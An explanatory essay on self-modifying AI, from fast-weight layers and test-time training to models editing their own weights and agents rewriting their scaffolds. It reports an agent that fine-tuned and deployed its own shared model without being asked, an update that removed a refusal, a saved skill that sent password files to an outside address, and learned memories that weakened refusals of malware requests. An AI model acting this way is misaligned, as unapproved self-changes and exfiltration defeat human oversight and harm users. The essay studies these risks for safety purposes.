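*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that linear attention is formally equivalent to a design from the early 1990s, in which a "slow" network, trained by gradient descent, changes the "fast weights" of another network while it runs. In current versions, the slow weights turn each token into a key, a value, a query and a learning rate. The matrix of fast weights typically starts at zero (*A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, 2022).

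If the update adds vkᵀ each time, a key that appears twice with the same value has that value stored twice, and the matrix returns double the right answer. Schlag and colleagues replaced this update with the delta rule, which looks up what the matrix already returns for the key and writes only the difference between that and the new value.

The delta rule is one step of gradient descent. Measure the matrix's error on the pair (k, v) as

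L(S) = ½‖Sk − v‖².

The entry Sᵢⱼ affects only the i-th output, which it multiplies by kⱼ. The slope of L with respect to Sᵢⱼ is therefore the i-th error times kⱼ. Writing this for all entries at once gives the gradient (Sk − v)kᵀ. A step of size β in the opposite direction is

S ← S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ = S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ.

For example, let S have a single row, (0, 0), and let k = (1, 0), v = 4 and β = 0.5.

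- At first, Sk = 0 and the difference is 4. The layer adds 0.5 × 4 × (1, 0), and S becomes (2, 0).
- If the same pair comes up again, Sk = 2 and the difference is 2. The layer adds 0.5 × 2 × (1, 0), and S becomes (3, 0).

More repetitions would bring the first entry closer to 4 without passing it. With plain addition, S would have gone to (4, 0) and then (8, 0).

A pair with the key (0, 1) would change only the second entry, so the two memories wouldn't interfere. A third key would have to overlap with at least one of them. A matrix for keys with d entries can store at most d pairs without interference, which is a serious limit for a long text. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, therefore added a gate that scales the whole matrix by a number α between 0 and 1 before each update. The layer clears its memory when α is near 0 and follows the ordinary delta rule when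 α is near 1. The slow weights calculate a new α for each token.

Yang and colleagues tested how often models with 1.3 billion weights could find a number hidden in about 4,000 tokens of text. The version with only the delta rule succeeded 18.6% of the time. Mamba2, another design that has a gate but no delta rule, succeeded 56.2% of the time. Gated DeltaNet, which has both, succeeded 92.2% of the time, but its success rate fell to 29.6% when the text was twice as long.

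Ordinary open models now include such layers. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, three Gated DeltaNet layers precede each full-attention layer. The Gated DeltaNet layers make up 24 of the 32 layers in the model with 4 billion weights, according to Qwen's description, and 45 of the 60 in the version with 397 billion. In the smaller model, the fast matrices hold about 12.6 million numbers, equal to roughly 0.3% of the model's weight count. Each new sequence starts with fresh matrices, so nothing stored in them carries over to another user's conversation.

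### Training on the text as it arrives

Test-time training (TTT) takes this idea further. A single matrix can represent only a linear relation between keys and values, so *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a model, such as a small neural network, as the running state. For each token, the model inside a TTT layer predicts one transformed version of the token from another. The layer then takes a gradient step on the error to update the model's weights.

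This creates two nested training loops. The inner loop changes the small model while the network processes its input. The outer loop is the network's ordinary training before release, which sets everything else, including the transformations that define the exercise. It adjusts these transformations so that training the small model on the exercise helps the whole network predict the next token.

In tests of models with up to 1.3 billion weights, TTT layers kept making better predictions as the text got longer, while Mamba, a competing design with a fixed-size state, stopped improving after 16,000 tokens. However, the TTT layers were slow. Sun and colleagues made training more than five times faster by rearranging the calculation, but they thought the larger versions could still take too long.

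Google's Titans is a related design with a neural memory that keeps learning as the model reads. Hope, an architecture from Google's *Nested Learning* (2025), also changes its own learning rule. It combines a self-modifying version of Titans, which generates its own keys, with a series of memory blocks that update at different frequencies. In the self-modifying part, some memories store content, while others produce the keys and values or set the learning rate and how much to retain. All of them change as text comes in. This makes stability harder to guarantee, because an update that raises the learning rate also makes the next update larger. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the design to images, had to limit the step size.

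#### End-to-end training

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, train their model during use on its ordinary task of predicting the next token, instead of on a special exercise. An attention window covers the most recent 8,000 tokens, and after every 1,000 tokens the model updates its weights with a gradient step, so they can retain information from older text. It also does this with text it has written itself.

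The steps change only the feedforward networks in the last quarter of the model's blocks. Each of those blocks also has a second feedforward network that stays fixed, which limits how much the model forgets of what it learned before release. The starting weights also have to be trained for these updates. In a small experiment, a model trained in the usual way gained little from updates at test time. When the researchers instead trained the starting weights to perform well after the updates, the model did almost as well as one with full attention.

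With 3 billion weights and 128,000 tokens of context, the model predicted text slightly better than a transformer with full attention and processed the prompt 2.7 times as fast. But training it on texts of 8,000 tokens took 3.4 times as long, and most training happens at short lengths. The model was also very bad at recalling details. When asked for a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens, it succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the transformer with full attention. A model with the same attention window and no test-time training scored 7%, so the weight updates did not help with this kind of recall. They seem to preserve the gist of a text but not its exact wording.

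#### In-place training

Designs like these usually require training a new model from scratch. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, instead adapted existing models. They took the last matrix of the feedforward network in selected blocks and let it change during reading, while the other matrices stayed fixed. After each chunk of text, the model adds

ΔW = ηV̂ᵀZ,

where η is the step size, Z contains the inputs to that matrix and V̂ contains targets built from the tokens that follow. The updated matrix can then continue a repeated pattern, as induction heads do with attention.

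The researchers gave two copies of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights the same further training, about 35 billion tokens, and added the updates to only one. On a set of long-text tasks, the updates raised accuracy from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000. At 4,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 96.6% to 96.1%. The updates added little running time or memory. The gains are modest, but the comparison is fair, and two larger models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, also improved.

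Later work has tried to make the updates smaller or more selective. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) adds a compact fast matrix to selected blocks, because updating the whole network would take a lot of compute. It updates this matrix once, using the prompt, before the model starts its answer. *Select-TTT* (2026) builds on the in-place design and makes its updates depend on the query.

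### Weights or running state?

Sun and colleagues write that the changing part of a TTT layer is "merely a hidden state, not a parameter". That description is reasonable for their design but harder to apply to in-place training, where the changing matrix holds knowledge from the original training and would count as a weight in any other model. Tandon and colleagues, by contrast, say that their model compresses what it reads into its weights.

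A delta-rule update is a gradient step whether one calls S a weight or a state, so the arithmetic doesn't settle which word is right. For most practical purposes, how long the change lasts matters more than what S is called. Feng and colleagues reset the matrix to its original values at the end of each document so that nothing carries over to the next, which makes the changes as temporary as an ordinary chatbot's stored keys and values. The changes also aren't self-modification in the strict sense, because they don't last and the model doesn't choose when or how they happen. In the experiment in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the model chose the edits.

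But the reset is a design choice. Tandon and colleagues mention earlier work on a robot controller that trained on its own video stream and improved much more when its developers left out the reset. A chatbot without the reset would have weights that depended on everything it had read, including text from strangers, so its developer's tests before release would apply only to its initial weights.

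Even in systems that update their weights while in use, some rules stay fixed. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, the slow weights and the delta rule stay the same from the first token to the last, and only the matrix S changes. In a TTT layer, the training task and the method of taking a gradient step don't change. Hope is the hardest case because its learning rate and its way of producing keys both change as it reads. But the formulas in its code that govern those changes, and the starting values set in training, stay the same however much text it reads. In Turing's terms, much more of the system is part of the state s, but the complete rule F is still fixed.

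## Can a model rewrite its own weights?

A language model can rewrite its own weights if people give it access to them, as experiments from 2025 and 2026 show. The experiments differ in how much they left to the model. In one it wrote its own training material, in another it wrote the new values of the weights, and in a third nobody had suggested changing the weights.

### Writing the training data

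Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, describe SEAL, a method that lets a language model write the material for its own fine-tuning. They call this material a self-edit. When the model has to learn the contents of a passage, its self-edit is a list of statements that restate the passage or follow from it. An ordinary fine-tuning program then trains the model on the passage and the list. In symbols,

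θ′ ← SFT(θ, SE),

where θ stands for the old weights, SE for the self-edit, SFT for supervised fine-tuning and θ′ for the new weights.

A model's first self-edits are only moderately useful, so the researchers trained the skill by trial and error, with one loop inside another:

1. The model reads a passage and writes five candidate self-edits.
2. In the inner loop, the program applies each self-edit separately, which produces five altered versions of the model.
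3. Each version answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program picks the self-edit whose version scored best. The altered versions play no further part.
5. In the outer loop, after 50 passages, the program fine-tunes the original model on the winning self-edits, so that it becomes more likely to write similar ones.

Each round therefore needs 250 altered versions of the model. Testing a self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, so a round would take two to three hours if the program tested the self-edits one at a time.

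Zweiger and colleagues tried this on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights. Without the passage in its context, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning on the passage alone raised the score only to 33.5%. Adding self-edits raised it to 39.7% before the outer loop and to 47.0% after two rounds of it, slightly better than the 46.3% achieved with statements written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. When the model had to absorb 200 passages at once, the benefit of the outer loop shrank from 7.3 percentage points to 2.8.

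The other test used visual puzzles, in which the model sees a few pairs of grids and has to work out the rule that turns one into the other. For each self-edit, the model chose from preset options that let it rotate or flip the examples to get more training data, and set the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. A small Llama model with 1 billion weights solved none of the puzzles from the examples alone. It succeeded 20% of the time with self-edits it chose before being trained to choose them, and 72.5% of the time after that training. The best settings that people had found gave 100%, but the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with good settings. The test was also small, with eight puzzles and five self-edits for each, so 72.5% means 29 successes in 40 attempts.

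SEAL has the forgetting problem that keeps most large models frozen. When the researchers gave the model one passage after another and updated its weights each time, its scores on the earlier passages gradually fell. The scores didn't collapse, though the training had never rewarded the model for keeping old knowledge.

SEAL restricts self-edits to training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies, although *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system. The model also doesn't judge whether a self-edit worked. In the experiments, questions and reference answers supplied with each passage determined the reward.

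### Writing the new values

Fan and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, edit its own weights without an optimiser. They gave it a Python session in which it could load its weight matrices, write new values into them and save the result. The session blocked any code that calculated gradients or ran a training procedure. In earlier work, a much stronger model had edited the weights of a small one.

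A session starts with a diagnosis, in which the model answers 256 practice math problems and receives its graded answers. In one session, 80.5% of the answers hit the 4,096-token limit before finishing, but 96% of the finished answers were correct. The model's diagnosis was "my reasoning is sound but I'm too verbose".

On each turn after that, the model takes one action. It can run code over the weights, have the network answer practice problems, or read the network's hidden states, which are the vectors that pass from layer to layer. It gets 20 runs of the network and 200 runs of code. In this session it compared the hidden states of 20 finished answers with those of 20 unfinished ones at layer 8. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gave a direction u. The model then weakened this direction in the two matrices through which the layer writes its output:

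W ← W − 0.05uuᵀW.

Suppose W would normally produce the output (2, 3), and u is (1, 0). The part of the output along u is 2. The edit removes 5% of that part, so the output becomes (1.9, 3).

The model checks an edit with a paired test. The edited and unedited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds, and the software reports how many answers went from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The model's first edits, in later layers, mostly lowered accuracy, and it dropped them. The layer-8 edit did better in all three of its tests, so the model submitted it. On 490 problems that no session had used, the edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3%.

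This gain is small. Fan and colleagues then ran sessions with a stricter procedure, reserving 300 practice problems that the model could not read or use. Before each submission, the software tested the edit on 256 of these problems and showed the model the result. The model then confirmed the submission or withdrew it.

In five of the first eight sessions, the model withdrew. Three times none of its edits had passed its own tests, and twice the check on the reserved problems showed a gain of only 0.2 percentage points. The three edits it submitted raised accuracy on the 490 unseen problems by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points. The 0.5-point gain could easily be due to chance, but the other two are far too large to be due to chance.

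The model gained the 6.6 points by adding 0.5 to one group of settings in all 48 of its Gated DeltaNet layers, whose memory matrix changes with every token. According to the model's own explanation, this makes the memory fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. The share of answers that hit the token limit, now 16,384, fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. This drop is about as large as the gain in accuracy, so the edited model probably improved mainly at finishing its answers and much less at mathematics.

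The paper's abstract also reports that the model's accuracy "only rises" over eight consecutive sessions. This is true of the sequence of submitted edits, but it's weak evidence that the improvements build on each other, because every session started from the original weights and differed only in its random seed. Three edits of unequal quality in random order will run from worst to best one time in six. Fan and colleagues suggest letting an edited model run the next session on itself, which would be a real test of repeated self-improvement.

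#### Whose weights change?

The model doing the editing runs on the same weights throughout a session. Its edits apply to a version that the software loads for testing, and the software restores the original weights before the model writes its next reply. The model is therefore working on a copy of itself, and its own reasoning doesn't get better or worse. The edits reach users only if somebody installs the submitted version.

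People also supplied much of what made the sessions work. In the opening message, the researchers told the model that the weights were its own, set the goal of getting better at competition mathematics, and explained how they would judge the result. They gave it practice problems with reference answers and a ready-made function for weakening a direction in a matrix. They also advised it to study its wrong and unfinished answers first, look for the components behind the failures, and keep an edit only if it helped on problems not used to choose it. They instructed it to submit nothing if no edit met that standard, so the withdrawals showed good judgement, but the model was also following an instruction. The model still contributed a lot by finding out where to intervene and what to write there.

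#### Repairing a damaged copy

Most edits to a working model fail, and it's hard to tell whether the editor was incompetent or no good edit existed. Fan and colleagues avoided this problem by creating a fault themselves. In a copy of the 27-billion-weight model, they overwrote eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 of 64 with random noise 200 times as large as the normal spread of the matrix's entries. The damaged copy solved none of 200 test problems. They told the model only that some values in a copy of its weights were corrupt, and asked it to find and repair the damage.

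The model first looked for the damage in the earliest layers, but its edits there didn't help. Then, for most of the matrices that write a layer's output, it divided the largest entry by the median entry. The ratio was 1,397 for the damaged matrix and at most 162 for the others. After some failed attempts, the model capped every entry at 15 times the median in the damaged matrix and in 19 healthy ones from the early layers.

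The copy's accuracy rose from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%, so the model had found the fault but lost much of the benefit by changing other matrices unnecessarily. The repair also raised accuracy on six sets of image problems, which the session had not included, from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

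The abstract's comparison to a broken robot that fixes itself is misleading, because the model that did the repair was running on undamaged weights. The damaged matrix was also easy to pick out with a simple statistic, because the researchers needed an extreme disturbance to break the model. Noise 20 or 60 times the normal spread had left it about as accurate as before.

#### What went wrong in smaller models

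Smaller models from the same family received the same task and tools. The one with 2 billion weights made no edits. Nine in ten pieces of code it wrote failed, and at one point it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights".

The model with 4 billion weights chose its edits at random or by guessing. In all 17 of its paired tests, the unedited version solved 40% to 50% of the problems and the edited version solved none. The model still kept adding edits, eventually changing 240 arrays of weights, and undid them only at the end.

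The model with 9 billion weights tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not detect a loss of accuracy. It concluded that its changes had made things worse or had no effect, and submitted them anyway. Its accuracy on unseen problems fell from 47.5% to 0%. None of the three smaller models repaired its damaged copy either.

Each of them had only one complete session per task, so it's unclear how often they would fail in the same way. But the failures show that access to the weights is not enough for a model to improve itself. Any program can overwrite numbers in a file, and most changes to a trained network make it worse. The largest model did better because it measured before it edited and dropped what its tests didn't support. Whether an ability that appears only in the largest of four models should be called "emergent" is a separate question.

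### Training that nobody asked for

In both of these experiments, researchers had asked the model to change its weights. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes what happened when nobody did. Irregular, an AI security company, built a system that used one open-weights model, meaning a model whose weights anyone can download, in two roles. One instance powered a coding agent. Another powered an application that translated plain-language requests into "kelp", a query language that Irregular had made up. For example, a request to subtract 1.09 from a rating and store the result in a new column should produce this line:

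`kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)`

The application initially got 0% of the test queries right. Irregular told the coding agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instruction didn't mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, some evaluation and training tools, the model's weights, and the mechanism for deploying a new model, so it could either repair the software around the model or change the model itself.

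The agent traced the problem to the model, fine-tuned it, and deployed the new version. The application and the agent loaded their weights from the same saved file, so every future instance of the agent would also use the new version.

This is technically less remarkable than what Fan and colleagues reported, since the agent used ordinary training. But the agent itself chose to train, which matters more for control. The agent probably wasn't trying to improve itself. It had a broken application to fix, fine-tuning is a normal way to fix one, and its successors changed because Irregular had given them the same model.

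Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the application itself. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the project's files suggested it, but they were less reliable at carrying out the full update. Irregular deliberately gave the agent every tool it needed, so the experiment shows that an ordinary maintenance request can lead to a new model, but not how often this happens in real companies.

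Such updates can have effects beyond the repair. In Irregular's experiments, they removed a learned refusal in one case and stored sensitive information in the weights in another. These changes affected every service and agent that used the model.

### Who decided on the change?

By the four tests of a claimed change, all these experiments are similar in level and duration but differ greatly in who decided on the change.

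| | SEAL | Weight editing by reasoning | Fine-tuning during a repair job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which level changed? | The weights | The weights of a copy | The weights that the application and the agent shared |
| How long does it last? | One test for the trial versions; otherwise until the next update or until someone restores the old weights | As long as someone keeps using the submitted version | Until someone restores or replaces the model |
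| What carried it out? | A fine-tuning program, using text or settings that the model wrote | Code that the model wrote, in a session that the researchers ran | Training and deployment tools that the agent ran |
| Who decided on it? | Researchers decided that the model would update; the model chose the material | Researchers asked for an edit; the model chose the values and whether to submit | The agent; people had asked for a fix and left the method open |

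In SEAL, the researchers decided beforehand that the model's weights would change, but the model chooses what to learn from. In the sessions run by Fan and colleagues, the researchers didn't know which weights the model would change, or whether it would change any. In Irregular's experiment, nobody had decided beforehand that the weights would change.

Irregular's case is also the clearest example of strict self-modification, because the agent both trained and installed the new version. Fan and colleagues' model produced an edit that would last, but installation was up to people. SEAL is a borderline case, since the model's text shapes the new weights but a program that the researchers control does everything else.

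### What a model needs to change its own weights

A chatbot that people reach through a website or an ordinary programming interface can't rewrite its own weights. It receives text and returns text. If a user asks it to make itself better at algebra, it may reply that it has done so, but no software turns the reply into new weights. To rewrite its weights, a model needs access to them, a way to alter them and a way to deploy the result.

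A model uses its weights to process every token, but it can't automatically read them, because the numbers don't appear as text in its context. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, far more than any context window holds. Fan and colleagues' model therefore used functions that loaded the matrices it named, and code that calculated summaries such as the largest entry.

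A model can alter its weights by using a training program with enough computing power, or by writing to the weights file if it has permission. The altered file has no effect until a server loads it. In the SEAL experiments and in Fan and colleagues' sessions, the researchers' software loaded new versions for testing. Irregular's agent could itself replace the model in service.

A company that keeps its weights on its own servers usually gives outside users none of this. Some companies do sell fine-tuning as a service, so an agent with the right password could order a new version of the model it runs on and switch an application over to it without access to the weights. Whoever hosts an open-weights model has everything needed to retrain it and can pass that access on to an agent, perhaps without thinking of it as permission to retrain. Irregular expects this to matter more as organisations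 run capable open models themselves and use the same model for several jobs.

Training a model and deploying one can each be a legitimate part of an engineer's work, but together they can produce lasting changes that nobody separately authorised. Irregular therefore recommends deciding explicitly whether an agent may modify the model at all, and how people will evaluate and approve the result. Fan and colleagues want a person to confirm every version a model makes of itself before anyone uses it. The system's layout also matters. If the coding agent and the application had loaded their weights from separate files, and the agent could have replaced only the application's file, the same repair would not have changed the agent's successors.

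## Can an agent rewrite its own instructions and code?

An agent can rewrite its own instructions and code if it is allowed to edit files that it later reads or runs. Its weights can stay fixed. Coding agents have improved themselves considerably this way, though in the best-documented experiments people controlled the model and the scoring, and chose which versions to build on.

### From one task to a standing instruction

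The scaffold determines much of the text in a model's context, so an agent that can edit its scaffold can change how it behaves later. It might add a memory note, reword its standing instructions, or save a skill, which is a written procedure that the software adds to the context when a similar task comes up. It can also write or change the code of its tools.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how one task can turn into a standing instruction. A user asks Claude Code to add a Git hook, a script that runs automatically at certain points in a programmer's work. The hook should send the project's local settings files, which often contain passwords, to an address that supposedly belongs to the team. The user also asks the agent to save the hook as the standard convention.

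1. During the task, the request is one message in the context, and it would normally lose its influence when the conversation ends.
2. Afterwards, software that turns experience into skills reads the record of the task and writes a skill for setting up such hooks.
3. Many tasks later, someone starts a new session and asks only for the standard Git hooks in a fresh copy of the project. The software retrieves the skill.
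4. The agent follows the skill and writes a hook that sends the new copy's private settings to the outside address.

Without the saved skill, the agent handles the last request safely. The weights are the same in both cases. The difference is an instruction in the scaffold, which lasts until someone edits or deletes the file. The first user asked for the convention, but the person in the later session never agreed to it.

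Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store an item from "activation authority", which is permission for the stored item to influence a later decision. An agent can keep a document or remember a preference without treating it as an instruction. In the Git example, the procedure entered the library because it had worked once, and the agent then followed it as if someone had approved it for every project.

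Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) separate three kinds of improvement in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*. An agent that corrects itself during a task but keeps nothing afterward has improved locally. If it saves the correction for later tasks, it has adapted persistently. They use "recursive development" only for changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future changes. The Git skill is persistent adaptation, because the software that writes skills didn't change. Researchers theorized about recursive development long before they built working systems that do it.

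### The Gödel machine: proof before every rewrite

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical machine that can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who built mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with a program for acting in the world and a second program, the proof searcher, which looks for rewrites and for proofs that they help. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the starting software (including the searcher itself), whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function. A typical utility function is the total reward the machine can expect from the current step t until the end of its life, T:

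u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)],

where s is the machine's state, Env is the state of its environment, r is the reward at each step and E means the expected value. The machine carries out a rewrite as soon as it has proved that

u(rewrite now) > u(leave the software as it is).

The right-hand side includes everything the unchanged machine might do later, such as finding a better rewrite. Making a rewrite that passes this test is therefore better than continuing to search.

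Some proofs would be easy. Suppose the machine has a million steps left and will spend 10% of them on one routine. A rewrite that takes 100 steps to install would make the routine twice as fast, saving about 50,000 steps. If the machine can use the extra time to earn reward, it can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile without calculating the total reward with or without it.

The machine may change its own utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. It could also delete its proof searcher, for example in a world where pressing the same lever forever brings the most reward. It can't change the rule by which the hardware turns one state into the next. Schmidhuber calls this rule F and describes it as "hardwired", so it corresponds to the fixed rule in Turing's account.

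One of two obstacles to building a useful Gödel machine is that it would have to ignore good rewrites whose value it couldn't prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber thinks this is little cause for worry, because people couldn't prove the value of those rewrites either.

The practical obstacle is more serious. Suppose a coding agent is considering a new tool that runs tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, point out that the tool's value depends on the model's training and on the task, and that a tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. A proof that the tool helps would need axioms about how a network with billions of weights will respond to the tool's output, and about the jobs people will give the agent. It's far easier to try the tool on a hundred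 tasks. But the results would support the change only for tasks like those, whereas a proof would cover everything the axioms describe.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine: testing instead of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine begins with one simple coding agent, which uses a frozen language model. The agent has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. The system then repeats the following steps:

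1. **Choosing a parent.** The system keeps an archive of agents and picks one at random, favouring agents with high scores and few working children. A simplified version of the rule would give each agent the weight score ÷ (1 + number of children). An agent that scores 40% and has three children gets 0.4 ÷ 4 = 0.1, while one that scores 30% and has none gets 0.3, so the system is three times as likely to pick the weaker agent. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance.
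2. **Proposing a change.** The parent analyses the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes a feature to add, following a procedure that the researchers wrote.
3. **Editing the code.** The parent receives this proposal as an ordinary programming task, with its own code as the project. The edited copy becomes a new agent, and the parent stays in the archive unchanged.
4. **Running the benchmark.** The system tests the new agent on a few programming tasks and gives it more if it does well. On SWE-bench, a collection of repair jobs in real Python projects, it starts with 10 tasks, adds 50 if the agent can still edit code, and adds another 140 for the strongest agents.
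5. **Keeping or discarding the result.** The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase. It doesn't need to beat its parent.

Editing an agent's code is itself a programming task, so Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at the benchmark also gets better at step 3.

After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had made changes that a human engineer might have made. They learned to view selected lines of a file and to replace a particular piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file. They also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best.

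The new code also improved results with models that weren't used in the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%. The improvements also carried over to another benchmark, Polyglot, where the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9%, double the original agent's score.

Some of the measured progress comes from choosing the winner on a small test. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, a gain of 24 percentage points. On the full benchmark the gain was 16.5 points, nearly a third smaller. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models need less elaborate scaffolds for benchmarks like these. The experiment is now more useful as evidence that the method works than as a measure of what coding agents can do.

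#### What the self-editing and the archive contributed

To test whether self-improvement mattered, the researchers ran a version in which the original agent made every edit, even if newer agents had become better programmers. This version made early gains but then largely stopped improving.

Another version of the system had no archive and always edited the latest agent that still worked, so one bad edit made all later progress harder. The full system could return to older agents or keep building on one that scored worse than its parent. Two such lower-scoring agents are among the ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

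A single run of this kind of search on SWE-bench takes about two weeks. Later systems search in other ways. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent partly by how well its descendants do, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on software problems.

### Hyperagents: editing the procedure for making edits

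The Darwin Gödel Machine could edit its tools but not the procedure that proposed what to change. That procedure was also designed for programming. The system relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at its task also gets better at editing its own code, which doesn't hold for tasks other than programming, such as writing poetry.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined two agents in one editable program. The task agent carries out the assigned task. The meta agent receives the program's code, the results of earlier versions and the number of rounds left. It can change anything in the program, including its own instructions and code. This is recursive development in Gong and colleagues' sense, because a change to the meta agent affects how it makes later changes.

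The researchers ran the system five times for 100 rounds on two jobs at once. One was to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. The other was to write reward functions, which are formulas for scoring a simulated four-legged robot while it learns to move. The table gives median scores on test tasks the agents had not seen.

| | Predicting acceptance | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
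| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Full Hyperagents system | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The full system's advantage over the version adapted by hand wasn't statistically significant, but it did about as well without needing an engineer to adapt it to each job. The starting agent scored zero in the first column because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the improvement came from learning the format.

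In the robot task, the agents practised by writing rewards for walking forward, and the test asked for rewards that would raise the robot's body as high as possible. The full system's agents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump. Agents from the version adapted by hand often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall.

#### Did it get better at improving?

To test the improvement procedure separately, Zhang and colleagues took agents from the finished runs and had them grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, a new task. They froze each meta agent and let it produce new task agents for 50 rounds. The original meta agent achieved a median gain of 0.0. Transferring both agents from an earlier run gave a gain of 0.630. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620 and transferring only the task agent gave 0.100, which indicates that mainly a better way of making improvements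 carried over.

During the earlier runs, the meta agents had written code to track the scores of successive versions and had started keeping a memory. In one entry, a meta agent wrote that version 55 judged papers most accurately but was "too harsh", while version 64 was more balanced but less accurate, and proposed combining their strengths. In later rounds, the meta agents read such entries before editing the code, so a note could influence the next change to the program.

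There is less evidence that the improvement compounds. When Zhang and colleagues let the system keep editing its meta agent during the mathematics job, the transferred agents reached 0.640 after 200 rounds, compared with 0.610 for a system that started from scratch. The difference wasn't statistically significant. The earlier experience gave the agents a head start, but it may not have raised the level they could eventually reach. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

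#### What stayed fixed

| Part of the system | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's weights | Fixed | Fixed |
| Agent's tools, prompts and workflow | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure for proposing changes | Fixed | Editable |
| Archive and choice of parents | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |
| Tasks and scoring | Fixed | Fixed |
| Sandbox and its limits | Fixed | Fixed |

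A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. Zhang and colleagues also tried letting Hyperagents edit the rule for choosing parents, and their preliminary results suggest this is feasible. The base model is fixed because retraining it would take far more computing power than editing a few files.

### How self-editing can change behaviour nobody meant to change

A new version of an agent can score higher on a benchmark that measures only programming skill even if it has become worse at something else. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call an agent's self-improvement "misevolution" when it has unintended and harmful effects.

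In one experiment, researchers let a coding agent work through SWE-bench for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. The agent used Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights. The researchers then asked it to write harmful software, with and without the saved strategies in its context. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them, and the share it successfully carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights were the same in both cases, and the strategies came from ordinary programming work.

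A likely explanation is that memories of successful tasks make an agent more likely to act. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports failures in which the stored experience was itself harmless. For example, advice about lighting something can be harmless in one setting but dangerous when a household robot applies it in another.

Shao and colleagues also studied shortcuts learned from feedback. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings. In one, a medical agent whose history favoured reassurance told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Across seven models, 71.8% of responses were unsafe on average, compared with none when the models had no memory. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the figure shows how easily a bad history can mislead a model, but not how often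 agents acquire one.

To see how such a habit might arise, they simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every 10 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then begun to associate refunds with good ratings. Each test used only 10 queries, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but the logs link the new habit to that refund and its rating.

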